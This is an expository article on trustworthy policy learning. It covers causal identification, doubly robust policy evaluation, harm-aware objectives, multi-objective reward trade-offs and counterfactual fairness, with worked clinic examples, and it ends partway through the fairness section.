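# Trustworthy policy learning: judging automated decisions by causal fairness and harm as well as reward

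## How a decision rule is learned from data

Policy learning is the use of data to choose a rule for making decisions about people. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists all study it, and the resulting rules can determine who gets a loan, a medical treatment, a hospital bed or release before trial. The people who build such a rule usually look for the one with the highest average reward. Researchers in trustworthy policy learning also want the rule to be fair with respect to characteristics such as race and sex, to avoid leaving people worse off than they would otherwise have been, and to produce decisions that can be explained. They state most of these further requirements in causal terms, which are already needed for the ordinary problem of maximising reward.

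Suppose a clinic must decide which patients should get an expensive course of treatment. It knows each patient's covariates $X$, such as age and severity of illness. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that maps $X$ to a decision $A$, where $A=1$ means treatment and $A=0$ means none. A policy can also give a probability for each decision. Later the clinic sees an outcome $Y$, here whether the patient has recovered after a year. The *reward* is the number that the clinic assigns to the result and tries to make large on average. In *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2017), it could be the benefit to the person minus the cost of treatment. The *value* of a policy is the average reward across the population if the policy made every decision.

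The word "would" makes that definition causal. Statisticians assign each patient two *potential outcomes*, $Y(1)$ with treatment and $Y(0)$ without it. The effect of the treatment on a patient is the difference, $Y(1)-Y(0)$, which nobody can observe because the clinic sees only the outcome that follows its decision. Under certain conditions, however, the data are enough to estimate the *conditional average treatment effect*, $\tau(x)=E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x]$, which is the mean of that difference among people with the same covariates.

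### Treat where the benefit exceeds the cost

In this example, a recovery counts as 1 and a failure to recover as 0. A course of treatment costs $c=0.10$ in the same units, so the clinic would pay for at most ten courses to gain one extra recovery. We also assume that the clinic knows only each patient's severity and that its patients fall into three groups.

| Group | Share of patients | Recover untreated | Recover treated | Effect $\tau$ | Effect minus cost |
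|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 40% | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| Moderate | 40% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Severe | 20% | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

The value of any policy equals the value of treating nobody plus $E[\pi(X)\{\tau(X)-c\}]$. Each group adds its own term to that average, regardless of what the clinic does with the others, so the clinic can decide for each group separately. Treating a group raises the total if its effect exceeds the cost, lowers it if the effect falls short, and makes no difference if the two are equal. The best policy therefore treats exactly those patients whose conditional average treatment effect is above the cost. Here that is only the moderate group, because the mild patients benefit from treatment by less than it costs. Treating nobody has a value of 0.56, treating everybody 0.566, and treating only the moderate group 0.62.

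A clinic that prioritised patients by risk would treat the severe ones, who are the most likely to stay ill. Treating only them lowers the value to 0.53, below that of treating no one. Real agencies do sort people by risk. In *Bridging the Gap*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues (2023) describe an Austrian employment service that predicted each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment and gave priority for support to people in the middle band. They question whether this is efficient, since job programmes often help some people more than others at the same level of risk. A risk score can still work if it ranks people in the same order as their benefit from treatment, but whoever uses it has to defend that assumption.

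Limits on the rule change which policy is best. *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs* (2021) shows that, with a fixed budget, the best policy ranks people by expected benefit per unit of expected cost and treats down the list until the money runs out. Other limits restrict the form of the rule. Athey and Wager mention simple decision trees that emergency staff can apply in the field, and fairness requirements that let a policy use only certain covariates. In *Who should be Treated?* (2015), Kitagawa and Tetenov proposed estimating the average welfare of every policy in a feasible class and choosing the one with the highest estimate. Suppose the clinic's guidelines allow only rules of the form "treat everyone at or above this severity". The clinic then cannot treat the moderate group without the severe one. The best allowed policy treats both and has a value of 0.59, which is 0.03 less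 than the best policy without the guidelines.

### Why past records mislead

The table gives the effects, but a real clinic must estimate them from patient records, and doctors do not choose at random which patients to treat.

In the textbook *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) describe a small invented study of heart transplants. Of 13 patients who received a heart, 7 died; of 7 who did not, 3 died. The death rate was higher among transplant patients because doctors had directed the hearts towards patients in critical condition, who made up 69% of the transplanted group and 43% of the rest. Two thirds of the critical patients died whether or not they had a transplant, and a quarter of the others died either way, so the operation made no difference in these data. Critical condition is a *confounder* here, a variable that influences both the decision and the outcome. Comparing patients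 with and without transplants within each level of the confounder, then averaging over the whole population, removes the distortion.

That remedy works only if the confounder is recorded. Suppose half the patients in the clinic's moderate group are frail, which doctors can see but the database does not record. Robust patients recover 70% of the time untreated and 90% treated; frail patients recover 30% and 60% of the time. The average effect is still 0.25. But if doctors treated 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the robust ones, 66% of treated patients would recover, compared with 62% of untreated patients. An analyst using these records would estimate the effect at 0.04, which is below the cost, and withdraw the treatment from the only group that should receive it.

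The error can also go in the opposite direction. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues give the example of a free tutoring programme that privileged students find easier to join. Because these students tend to do better on tests anyway, the programme looks more effective than it would be for students in general. Past decisions also distort simple predictions of outcomes. If jobseekers who used to get priority support found work partly because of it, a model trained on their records will underestimate the risk that such jobseekers stay unemployed once the agency stops giving that support.

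Three conditions license the step from records to potential outcomes.

*Consistency* means that a treated patient's recorded outcome is her $Y(1)$ and an untreated patient's is her $Y(0)$. It fails when one label covers several treatments. Hernán and Robins imagine a man who gains 20 kilograms. He may have a fatal heart attack if he gained the weight by giving up exercise but not if he gained it by eating more, so "his outcome under a gain of 20 kilograms" has no definite meaning. Statisticians usually also assume that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, which is false for vaccination.

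*No unmeasured confounding* means that among patients with the same recorded covariates, the choice of whom to treat was as good as random. No amount of data can test this, because a test would have to compare how treated and untreated patients would have fared under the same decision, and that outcome is always missing for one of the two groups. Case files typically omit, for example, the impressions a judge or caseworker forms in person, which may affect the decision.

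*Overlap*, also called positivity, means that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each decision. If doctors had given a heart to every critical patient, the records would include no critical patients who went without one. Unlike the previous condition, overlap can sometimes be checked.

The general idea behind these conditions is *identification*. A causal quantity is identified if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data would fix its value. Without added assumptions, the transplant records are compatible with a helpful, harmful or useless operation. If critical condition is assumed to be the only confounder, they are compatible only with a useless one. Identification comes before estimation because a larger sample cannot make up for its absence. Hernán and Robins call the conditions "often heroic" when nobody has randomised the treatment. Randomisation secures them by design.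 In 2008 the US state of Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. About 90,000 people entered, and about 35,000 won the right to apply. Wager (2024), in the textbook draft *Causal Inference*, explains that simply comparing winners with losers gives an unbiased estimate of that right's effect on the entrants. Few institutions could decide bail or child protection cases by such a lottery.

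### Estimating the value of a policy

If the three conditions hold, an analyst can estimate what a policy would have achieved without trying it on anyone. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) sets out the main methods.

A regression estimate starts from a model $\hat\mu(a,x)$ that predicts the reward from the decision and the covariates. For each patient, the analyst computes the predicted reward under the new policy's decision, then averages these predictions. The estimate's accuracy depends on the model, which may fit well where past decisions were common but poorly where the new policy departs from them.

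An inverse-probability estimate needs no model of the reward. It uses only the patients whose actual decision agrees with the new policy, and weights each by one over the probability, $\hat e(a\mid x)$, that a similar patient would get that decision. In the transplant study, a critical patient had a 75% chance of getting a heart, so each one who got a heart counts as 1.33 patients to make up for those who did not. The estimate is unbiased when the probabilities are right, but it can be very unstable because a patient who got a decision that had a 1% chance counts as a hundred patients.

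The *doubly robust* estimate combines the two. It takes the regression prediction as a baseline and corrects it with the weighted errors that the model makes on actual patients:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid X_i)\,\hat\mu(a,X_i)+\frac{\pi(A_i\mid X_i)}{\hat e(A_i\mid X_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat\mu(A_i,X_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $Y_i$ is the reward of patient $i$. As an example of the correction, ignoring cost, imagine that the clinic had decided whether to treat its moderate patients by tossing a coin. Their true recovery rate under treatment is 0.75, but the model's estimate is 0.70. For a policy that treats them all, each untreated patient contributes 0.70. A treated patient who recovered contributes $0.70+2(1-0.70)=1.30$, and one who did not contributes $0.70+2(0-0.70)=-0.70$. Treated patients therefore average 0.80 and untreated patients 0.70, so the overall average is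 0.75, the true rate. If the model had been right and the treatment probabilities wrong, the model's errors would have averaged out to zero and the estimate would still have been correct. Only one of the two needs to be right. Neither corrects for the unrecorded frailty, since both use only recorded covariates.

To learn a policy, the analyst computes such an estimate for every policy in the class and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Analysts usually judge this choice by its *regret*, the value of the best policy in the class minus the value of the chosen one. Athey and Wager prove that with doubly robust scores, and under regularity conditions, regret is at most of the order of $\sqrt{\mathrm{VC}(\Pi)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of records and $\mathrm{VC}(\Pi)$, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class $\Pi$ of policies is. Quadrupling the data halves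 the bound, and a more flexible class needs more data to achieve the same bound. Kitagawa and Tetenov had already found the same rate for studies in which the probabilities of treatment are known. Neither result requires an accurate estimate of every effect, since a clinic that estimates the moderate effect at 0.18 instead of 0.25, for example, still makes the right decision.

Regret bounds can be overly reassuring. As Opocher (2026) points out in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, regret in this literature is an average over all the samples one might have drawn, so a bound on it applies to the procedure and not to the particular policy learned from one dataset. The clinic should also evaluate its chosen policy on records that were not used to choose it, because the policy with the highest of many noisy estimates tends to look better than it is. The bounds also concern only average reward.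 *Policy Learning with $\alpha$-Expected Welfare* (2025) observes that research in economics and statistics has mainly sought the policy with the best mean outcome, assuming no unmeasured confounding. Newer work relaxes parts of this approach but keeps its methods. For example, *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) uses doubly robust scores to find policies that still perform well when the future population differs from the recorded one.

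### Causal graphs and structural causal models

Potential outcomes are enough to define the value of a policy, but studying how a characteristic such as sex influences a decision requires a model of the whole system. A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow for each possible direct influence, and its arrows never form a cycle. The clinic's graph has arrows $X\to A$, $X\to Y$ and $A\to Y$. Omitting an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out a direct effect of one variable on another.

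We now add a *protected attribute* $S$, a characteristic on which decisions should not improperly depend, such as the patient's sex. Sex might influence the decision directly, $S\to A$, or through a blood test whose results differ between men and women, $S\to M\to A$. The test result $M$ is then a *mediator*, a variable through which a cause acts on its effect. Adjusting for every recorded variable can be a mistake. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) explains that adjusting for a confounder removes a distortion, while adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect one wants to measure, and adjusting for a common result of two variables creates a new association between them. A variable's role depends on the direction of the arrows, which the analyst usually has to supply from outside the data.

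A *structural causal model* adds equations to the graph. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and of unobserved background factors $U$. For the clinic, leaving out $S$ and $M$:

$$X=f_X(U_X),\qquad A=f_A(X,U_A),\qquad Y=f_Y(X,A,U_Y)$$

To represent an action, one replaces the equation for $A$ with a fixed value $a$ and leaves the other equations unchanged. Judea Pearl writes this as $do(A=a)$. The result, $f_Y(X,a,U_Y)$, is the potential outcome $Y(a)$. Putting a policy into use likewise replaces the doctors' old habits, $f_A$, with the rule $A=\pi(X)$, and Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, define the outcome under a policy in a similar way. Both replacements assume that the other equations stay the same. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, a comparison of the main causal frameworks, warn that they may change, for instance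 when a treatment affects how patients behave or how staff measure the outcome.

### Prediction, intervention and counterfactual

These models distinguish three kinds of question that people often confuse. The first is about prediction: what outcomes to expect among patients who in fact received the treatment. The second is about intervention: what outcomes to expect if the clinic gave the treatment to everyone. The third is about a *counterfactual*: what would have happened to a particular patient, who received the treatment and did not recover, if she had not received it.

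Wang and colleagues use a bet to show how interventional and counterfactual reasoning differ. Someone offers you 10,000 dollars for calling a coin toss correctly, and you say heads and lose. In interventional terms, calling tails is no better than calling heads, because either wins half the time. But given that you said heads and lost, the coin must have landed tails, so the counterfactual is that calling tails would have won you the money.

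A structural causal model yields a counterfactual in three steps, which the literature calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the background factors from what actually happened.
2. Change the variable in question by replacing its equation.
3. Recompute the outcome, using the background factors from step 1.

Hardt and Recht apply the steps to a commuter who picks one of two routes. On half of all days traffic is bad everywhere, and on the others a route is clear unless it has an accident. Each route has an accident with probability 1/2. This morning the commuter took route 1 and got stuck, and we want the probability that route 0 would have been clear. Three equally likely combinations could explain the delay: a bad day, an accident on route 1, or both. Two of them involve a bad day, so the probability of a bad day rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Route 0 would have been clear only if the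 day was not bad, which has probability 1/3, and route 0 had no accident, which has probability 1/2, so the answer is 1/6. Skipping the first step gives 1/4, the probability that route 0 is clear on an average day. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) state the general relation in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*: without the action step the procedure gives predictions, without the inference step it gives the results of interventions, and counterfactuals need both. The same equations can also be used to build nested counterfactuals, which hold a mediator at the value it would have had under a different cause.

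Each question requires stronger assumptions than the one before, and for counterfactuals even a perfect experiment may not be enough. Suppose half of all patients recover with a certain drug and half recover without it. In one model, the drug has no effect on anyone. In another, it cures every patient who would have stayed ill and prevents the recovery of every patient who would have got well. Both models have the same graph and predict the same result in any randomised trial. But a treated patient who did not recover would have recovered without the drug under the second model and not under the first. The models differ in how $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ are related within the same person, and no experiment can observe both outcomes for one person. The average effect is zero in both models, so a policy's average reward can hide harm to individuals.

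## Why reward alone is not enough

A policy can harm some individuals even when its average reward is high, so some researchers want policies to be *trustworthy* as well as rewarding. The idea came to policy learning from medical ethics, through several efforts to write principles for artificial intelligence.

### Five principles, four of them from medicine

*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared 47 principles for AI from six documents, whose sources included a UK parliamentary committee and a European ethics group. It found that four principles long familiar in bioethics fitted them surprisingly well. *Beneficence* means promoting well-being. *Non-maleficence* means not doing harm, and the harms the six documents discuss are mostly invasion of privacy and misuse of the technology. *Autonomy* means that people keep the power to choose which decisions they hand over to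 a machine and can take them back, as a pilot can switch off the automatic pilot. *Justice* covers ending unfair discrimination, sharing benefits and not damaging social institutions that already work. The paper added a fifth principle, *explicability*, which combines intelligibility and accountability. It argued that the other four depend on explicability because nobody can tell whether a system does good or harm without some understanding of what it does.

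They also remark that "do only good" and "do no harm" look logically equivalent but are distinct principles. A policy can help some people and harm others, but its average effect reflects only the number helped minus the number harmed, not the two numbers separately.

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which sets out four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Beneficence is no longer a separate principle, and well-being is the general aim instead. This changes little for policy learning, since the reward already represents the good that a policy is meant to do. Thiebes, Lins and Sunyaev (2020) kept all five principles, including beneficence, as the foundation of their concept in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023) then turned the five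 into requirements on a learned policy in *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*.

Applying these principles to a policy is not quite straightforward, because Floridi and colleagues wrote them for the people who build and govern AI, whereas a policy is only a function from covariates to decisions. Given a causal model, we can define what it means for such a function to be harmless or just. But whether a patient may refuse the treatment, or a doctor may overrule the recommendation, depends on the clinic and not on $\pi$. Of the principles, Li and colleagues define only non-maleficence precisely.

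### The argument and its premises

The case for judging policies by more than their value rests on four premises.

1. The value of a policy is an average over people.
2. The reward that enters the average usually stands in for something harder to measure, or measures what the decision maker gains.
3. Policies of similar value can differ in whom they harm, in why they decide as they do, and in whether anyone can explain them.
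4. Such differences matter morally.

If all four are true, an institution that knows a policy's value does not yet know whether it should adopt the policy.

The first premise is true by definition, and Li and colleagues work out what it implies when the outcome is simply good ($Y=1$) or bad ($Y=0$). They sort people into *principal strata*, groups whose members share the same pair of potential outcomes. Treatment helps those with $Y(0)=0$ and $Y(1)=1$, harms those with $Y(0)=1$ and $Y(1)=0$, and makes no difference to the rest. The conditional average treatment effect is then

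$$\tau(x)=P(\text{helped}\mid X=x)-P(\text{harmed}\mid X=x).$$

A policy that maximises reward treats people when the share helped minus the share harmed exceeds the cost, so the share harmed never matters on its own. The policy makes the same decision for a group in which treatment helps 60% and harms 40% as for one in which treatment helps 20% and harms nobody. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* that this is why rules based on conditional average effects may leave many individuals worse off.

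The harm comes from acting on averages without knowing which patients treatment would harm. If the clinic recorded everything that determines how a patient responds, every group of patients with the same covariates would fall into a single stratum. If it could also decide separately for each group, it would never treat a patient whom treatment harms, because doing so would lower the average. Better data would therefore reduce the harm, but no clinic records everything that determines how patients respond.

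The second premise holds for only some rewards. Li and colleagues describe an advertising agency that earns money only when it shows a user an advertisement and the user buys. Its reward is $AY-A\,c(X)$, where $c(X)$ is the cost of showing the advertisement, so it should show the advertisement to everyone whose chance of buying afterwards exceeds the cost. Suppose 60% of a group of users would buy unprompted, but the advertisement irritates some of them and only 50% buy after seeing it. If a sale earns the agency 1 and showing the advertisement costs 0.10, the agency makes 0.40 per user by showing it and nothing by not showing it. The agency therefore shows the advertisement, and the seller loses one sale for every ten users.

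Even without such a conflict of interest, a good reward is hard to write down. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) repeat an example about how hard it is to assign a value to a scuffed wall or a clean fork dropped on the floor. But the natural remedy for a bad reward is a better one. For example, the seller could pay the agency for additional sales instead of all sales. The second premise alone therefore supports more careful measurement, but does not settle whether policies must satisfy anything besides reward.

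It is easy to show that the third premise can hold. Suppose two lenders turn away exactly the same applicants, but one refuses people with past arrears and the other refuses members of an ethnic minority, who in this pool happen to be the people with arrears. Or suppose one lender applies a rule short enough to fit on a postcard and the other uses a model that no employee can follow. In each case both lenders make the same decisions, so they earn the same reward. For harm, there is also evidence from a realistic case. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, used data from a randomised trial to model how patients respond to different doses of a drug. Choosing doses by their treatment effects led to needlessly harmful doses. With an objective that counted harm, they found doses that were significantly less harmful and no less effective. This is one dosing problem, and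 the harm in it depends on the causal model they assumed, but it suggests that the less harmful of two equally good policies can be worth looking for.

When policies have the same average reward, even someone who firmly believes in judging them by average reward can choose between them by harm or fairness, because doing so sacrifices no reward. The fourth premise becomes contentious when avoiding harm means accepting a lower average reward.

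### Fifty helped and thirty harmed

Li and colleagues compare two policies. The bold policy helps 50% of patients and harms 30%, while the cautious policy helps 15% and harms none. Ignoring the cost of treatment, the bold policy raises the recovery rate by $0.50-0.30=0.20$ and the cautious one by 0.15, so average reward favours the bold policy. Li and colleagues consider it clear that the cautious policy is more suitable if individuals must not be harmed. That is true, but a defender of the bold policy rejects that requirement.

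Such a defender can point out that the cautious policy leaves five more patients in every hundred ill than the bold one does. If the outcome is survival, five more patients die. Those five are as real as the thirty whom the bold policy harms, even if nobody can name them. Before treatment, no patient knows which stratum she belongs to, so every patient who wants to recover should choose the bold policy. It seems odd for a clinic to protect its patients by refusing what every one of them would rationally ask for. The defender can add that harm depends on the baseline. If the bold policy is already in use, switching to the cautious one leaves ill at least 35 patients in every hundred who would otherwise have recovered.

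The economist John Harsanyi generalized this style of reasoning in a 1955 theorem, which *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) restates. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences among risky prospects follow expected utility, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member's expected utility is the same in both. It follows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Someone who wants to give harm a special status has to reject one of these assumptions, most obviously the last. For example, a treatment that raises recovery from 30% to 50% might help 20% of patients and harm none, or help 50% and harm 30%. If patients care only about recovering, each has the same prospects in both cases, so the last assumption requires the group to be indifferent between them,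 but someone who believes in "do no harm" would prefer the first. The defender will answer that the two cases would look the same in any trial, and will ask why five people should die for the sake of a difference that nobody can observe.

The reply from medical ethics is that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2024), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, build this asymmetry into utilities defined over pairs of potential outcomes. In the example, if a harm counts $w$ times as much as a benefit, the bold policy scores $0.50-0.30w$ and the cautious one 0.15, so the cautious policy wins once $w$ exceeds $7/6$, about 1.17. A defender of the bold policy therefore has to hold that harming a patient is at most slightly worse than failing to help one. The threshold is this low partly because the cautious policy helps 15% of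 patients. If it helped only 5%, $w$ would have to exceed 1.5. The fourth premise therefore does not need an absolute ban on harm, but how much reward it justifies giving up depends on $w$, which the principles do not specify.

### Putting the values into the reward

The most serious objection to this argument is that the problem is an incomplete reward, not maximisation. On this view, a clinic should decide how bad a harm is and subtract that from the reward, and a bank should do the same for refusing someone a loan because of her race. Once the reward includes everything that matters, the policy with the highest value strikes the best balance by construction. A further requirement would then either change nothing or force the institution to adopt a policy that is worse by its own standards.

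In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) defended a related hypothesis about intelligence rather than ethics. They proposed that the abilities of people, animals and machines can all be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This reward is a *scalar*, a single number, which they hold can represent weighted combinations of several objectives as well as attitudes to risk. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that weighted combinations cannot represent some trade-offs, and that a machine which maximises one number is dangerous even if doing so makes it intelligent. They would keep the objectives separate, as a list of rewards.

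Philosophers have a more general version of the objection. To *consequentialise* a moral theory is to rank outcomes so that the acts it permits are exactly those with the best available outcome. Suppose a theory forbids a doctor to kill one patient even to stop two other doctors from killing one each. If all killings are equally bad, the theory forbids the act with the best outcome. But if rankings can differ from person to person, a killing by this doctor can be worse in her ranking than two by others. Refraining, which the theory requires, then has the best outcome in her ranking. Some philosophers hold that we can restate any plausible moral theory in this way. If so, "maximise" rules out no plausible moral view, and nobody can object to maximising as such.

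The claim may well be right, but it gives a clinic little help. The doctor's ranking puts outcomes in which she herself kills at the bottom because the theory already forbids killing, so the ranking does not explain the prohibition. A formal result that Skalse and Abate mention has a similar limitation. For any policy that makes a definite decision in each situation, a reward of 1 for each decision that agrees with the policy and 0 for each that does not makes that policy optimal. But writing down such a reward requires already knowing the right decisions. Skalse and Abate call the problem "rather trivial" on this reading and turn to a more demanding one, in which the reward must put all policies in the right order, including the imperfect ones. That standard is more useful because a learning method seldom finds the best policy and needs a way to compare flawed ones.

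Much less is possible by this standard. Skalse and Abate consider rules that rank policies by their scores on several rewards. They prove that a single reward can reproduce such a ranking only if the rule amounts to a fixed weighted sum of the scores. Apart from degenerate cases, a single reward cannot reproduce a rule that gives one score absolute priority, requires one score to reach a threshold, or ranks policies by their worst score.

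Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, approach the question through preferences. They show that a single reward suffices exactly when preferences satisfy five axioms. The fifth concerns sequences of decisions over time. For one round of decisions, such as the clinic's, the first four are enough, and these are the classical axioms of expected utility:

- *Completeness*: one can compare any two prospects.
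- *Transitivity*: the comparisons do not go round in a circle.
- *Independence*: if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when one mixes both in equal measure with the same third prospect.
- *Continuity*: for a prospect that ranks between two others, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good.

Limits on harm break the third axiom. If the clinic chooses the policy with the most net recoveries among those that harm at most 20% of patients, it prefers the cautious policy to the bold one, which harms 30%. The clinic can mix each policy with treating nobody by applying it to a randomly chosen half of the patients. The bold policy then harms 15% of all patients, which the limit allows, and raises recovery by 10 percentage points. The cautious policy raises it by only 7.5, so the clinic's preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues give an example of the same form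 and another in which a constraint breaks continuity.

It seems too quick to conclude that limits on harm are irrational. Independence is persuasive for a gamble in which only one branch comes true, since the branch that does not happen should not affect how one judges the branch that does. But when a clinic treats half its patients, both the treated and untreated groups are real, and the smaller programme harms half as many people as treating everyone would. Someone who cares about the total number harmed can reasonably judge the smaller programme differently.

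Fairness raises an even simpler problem. Suppose a clinic has two equally large groups, men and women with the same condition, and wants above all to be even-handed, so that treating both groups and treating neither each rank above treating only one. Let $a$ be the reward for treating the men and $b$ the reward for treating the women, with 0 for leaving a group untreated. For "neither" to rank above "only the women", $b$ must be negative. For "both" to rank above "only the men", $b$ must be positive. No reward can meet both conditions, even one that depends on the patient's sex, because even-handedness is a property of the whole pattern of decisions and the reward scores each decision separately. Abel and colleagues use an example with the same structure, in which an agent must act differently in two situations but may choose which action to take in which.

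An objector could still defend reward by scoring whole policies instead of single decisions. An institution with a finite list of policies can number them from worst to best under any ranking and pick the highest number. (With continuous quantities, this fails for rankings that give one quantity absolute priority over another, as Vamplew and colleagues point out.) But in policy learning, reward means a number for the result of a decision, averaged over people. An objector who calls the policy score "reward" has therefore accepted that policies must be judged by more than that average.

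Harm to individuals is different, because a number for each patient can represent it. The clinic can therefore write a penalty for harm into its reward, but it cannot determine from its data alone what a policy is then worth. The penalty depends on what would have happened to the same patient under the other decision, and Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the expected value of a utility with such a penalty is not identified.

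### Four ways to combine a value with reward

People who agree that harm should count can still disagree about how. Suppose the clinic has five policies to choose from and knows exactly how many patients in every hundred each one helps and harms, although this is usually impossible to know. *Net gain* is the number helped minus the number harmed.

| Policy | Helped | Harmed | Net gain | Net gain minus number harmed |
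|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 50 | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Broad | 39 | 20 | 19 | −1 |
| Narrow | 20 | 2 | 18 | 16 |
| Cautious | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Clumsy | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Average reward alone selects Bold.

*A weighted term.* The clinic can subtract a penalty for each patient harmed. With a penalty of 1, as in the last column, it selects Narrow. This is the most convenient method because the usual learning methods still apply. As *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes, a weighted sum of several rewards is itself a reward. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the harm in each record, subtracts a penalty from the recorded outcome, and runs a standard algorithm on the adjusted data. The penalty may not need to be set precisely. Here any value between about 0.07 and 1.5 leads to Narrow, a smaller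 one to Bold and a larger one to Cautious.

No penalty on harm makes a weighted sum choose Broad. On a graph of net gain against harm, Broad lies just below the straight line from Narrow to Bold, so one of those two always scores higher. This is the limitation Vamplew and colleagues mean when they write that weighted sums miss some trade-offs. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) adds a moral objection, that a weighted sum lets enough of one good make up for violations that should not be negotiable. For example, with a penalty of 1, a policy that harmed 20 patients would beat Narrow if it helped 57.

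The clinic can instead set a hard limit on harm and maximise net gain within it. If it allows at most 20 patients in every hundred to be worse off, it selects Broad. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) seeks such a guarantee, $P\{Y(\pi(X))<Y(0)\}\le\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the highest harm rate the clinic will accept. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* likewise looks for policy changes that improve welfare while keeping the worst-case harm below a specified level. A limit is easy to state and audit, but harm carries no extra weight until it exceeds the limit, when the policy is ruled out. Broad helps 19 more patients than Narrow and harms 18 more, for one additional net recovery, yet with a limit of 19 the clinic would have selected Narrow. A policy can also meet the limit without being good. For example, a clinic that treats each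 patient with probability $\alpha$, whatever her condition, always complies.

Constraints can also make randomised policies attractive. If the clinic applied Bold to a random 64% of patients and Narrow to the others, it would harm just under 20 and achieve a net gain of about 19.3, more than Broad does. But if a patient asked why she got the riskier regime, the clinic could only say that she was chosen at random. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites the fact that, in general, the best policy for a constrained goal may have to be randomised, whereas a single reward can always be maximised without randomising.

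Under *lexical priority*, the clinic first minimises harm and considers net gain only to break ties, so it selects Cautious. The rule suits values that one regards as beyond trade, but even a tiny risk of harm can change its result. Treating nobody harms no one, so if Cautious harmed a single patient in a million, the clinic would have to treat nobody and give up 15 recoveries in every hundred patients. Almost every real treatment harms someone, so a clinic that followed the rule strictly would treat almost nobody. Institutions tend to reserve such priority for a few values. For example, the 2019 European guidelines, as described in *Ethics Guidelines for AI* (Gasparotti and Hoffmann, 2019), call for reasoned trade-offs when principles conflict but do not allow human dignity to be balanced against anything else.

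*Choice from a Pareto frontier.* The clinic can also delay deciding how to weigh recoveries against harm. It first discards any policy if another is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. This removes only Clumsy, because Narrow gains more and harms fewer patients. The other four policies form the *Pareto frontier*, and a person or committee compares their figures and chooses among them. They would see, for instance, that moving from Bold to Narrow means two fewer net recoveries but 28 fewer patients harmed. Seeing this may persuade people who could never have agreed on a penalty for harm in advance.

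Vamplew and colleagues recommend this approach for AI systems in general. In their scheme, a learning algorithm computes the best policy for each trade-off people might want, an overseer selects one, and people review the results and change the selection if they dislike them. They argue that the engineers who build a system should not settle the trade-off, because they are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers and may not be responsible for its use. They also argue that a record of the choice helps to explain a bad result later. With separate objectives, people can tell which trade-off led to the action and what a different one would have done, whereas with a single reward they can tell only that the action maximised the reward.

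The committee still has to choose among the policies on the frontier, and which policies are on it depends on which values the clinic has measured. If the clinic measures only net gain and harm, choosing Clumsy would be a mistake. But if Clumsy were the only one of the five policies that gave men and women the same chance of treatment, it would be on the frontier once the clinic also measured fairness. Whether some measures of causal fairness favour policies that every stakeholder would want to replace depends on how fairness is defined.

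## Counterfactual fairness: would the decision have been the same?

A clinic that treats equal shares of men and women may still refuse a particular woman whom it would have treated as a man. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a definition for such individual cases: a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. They mean more than changing an entry on a form. In a structural causal model, a change of sex or race also changes whatever sex or race influences, such as schooling and test scores, while the person's background factors stay as they are. (Whether it makes sense to vary a person's race at all is a separate dispute.)

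With $S$ for the protected attribute, $X$ for the other covariates and $U$ for the background factors, a decision $A$ is *counterfactually fair* if, for every $x$ and $s$,

$$P\big(A_{S\leftarrow s}(U)=a\mid X=x,S=s\big)=P\big(A_{S\leftarrow s'}(U)=a\mid X=x,S=s\big)$$

for every decision $a$ and every value $s'$ that the attribute can take. Kusner and colleagues wrote this for a prediction $\hat Y$ instead of a decision $A$. The subscript $S\leftarrow s'$ means that one sets the attribute to $s'$ and recomputes everything that depends on it. Both sides concern the same people, those whose actual record is $(x,s)$.

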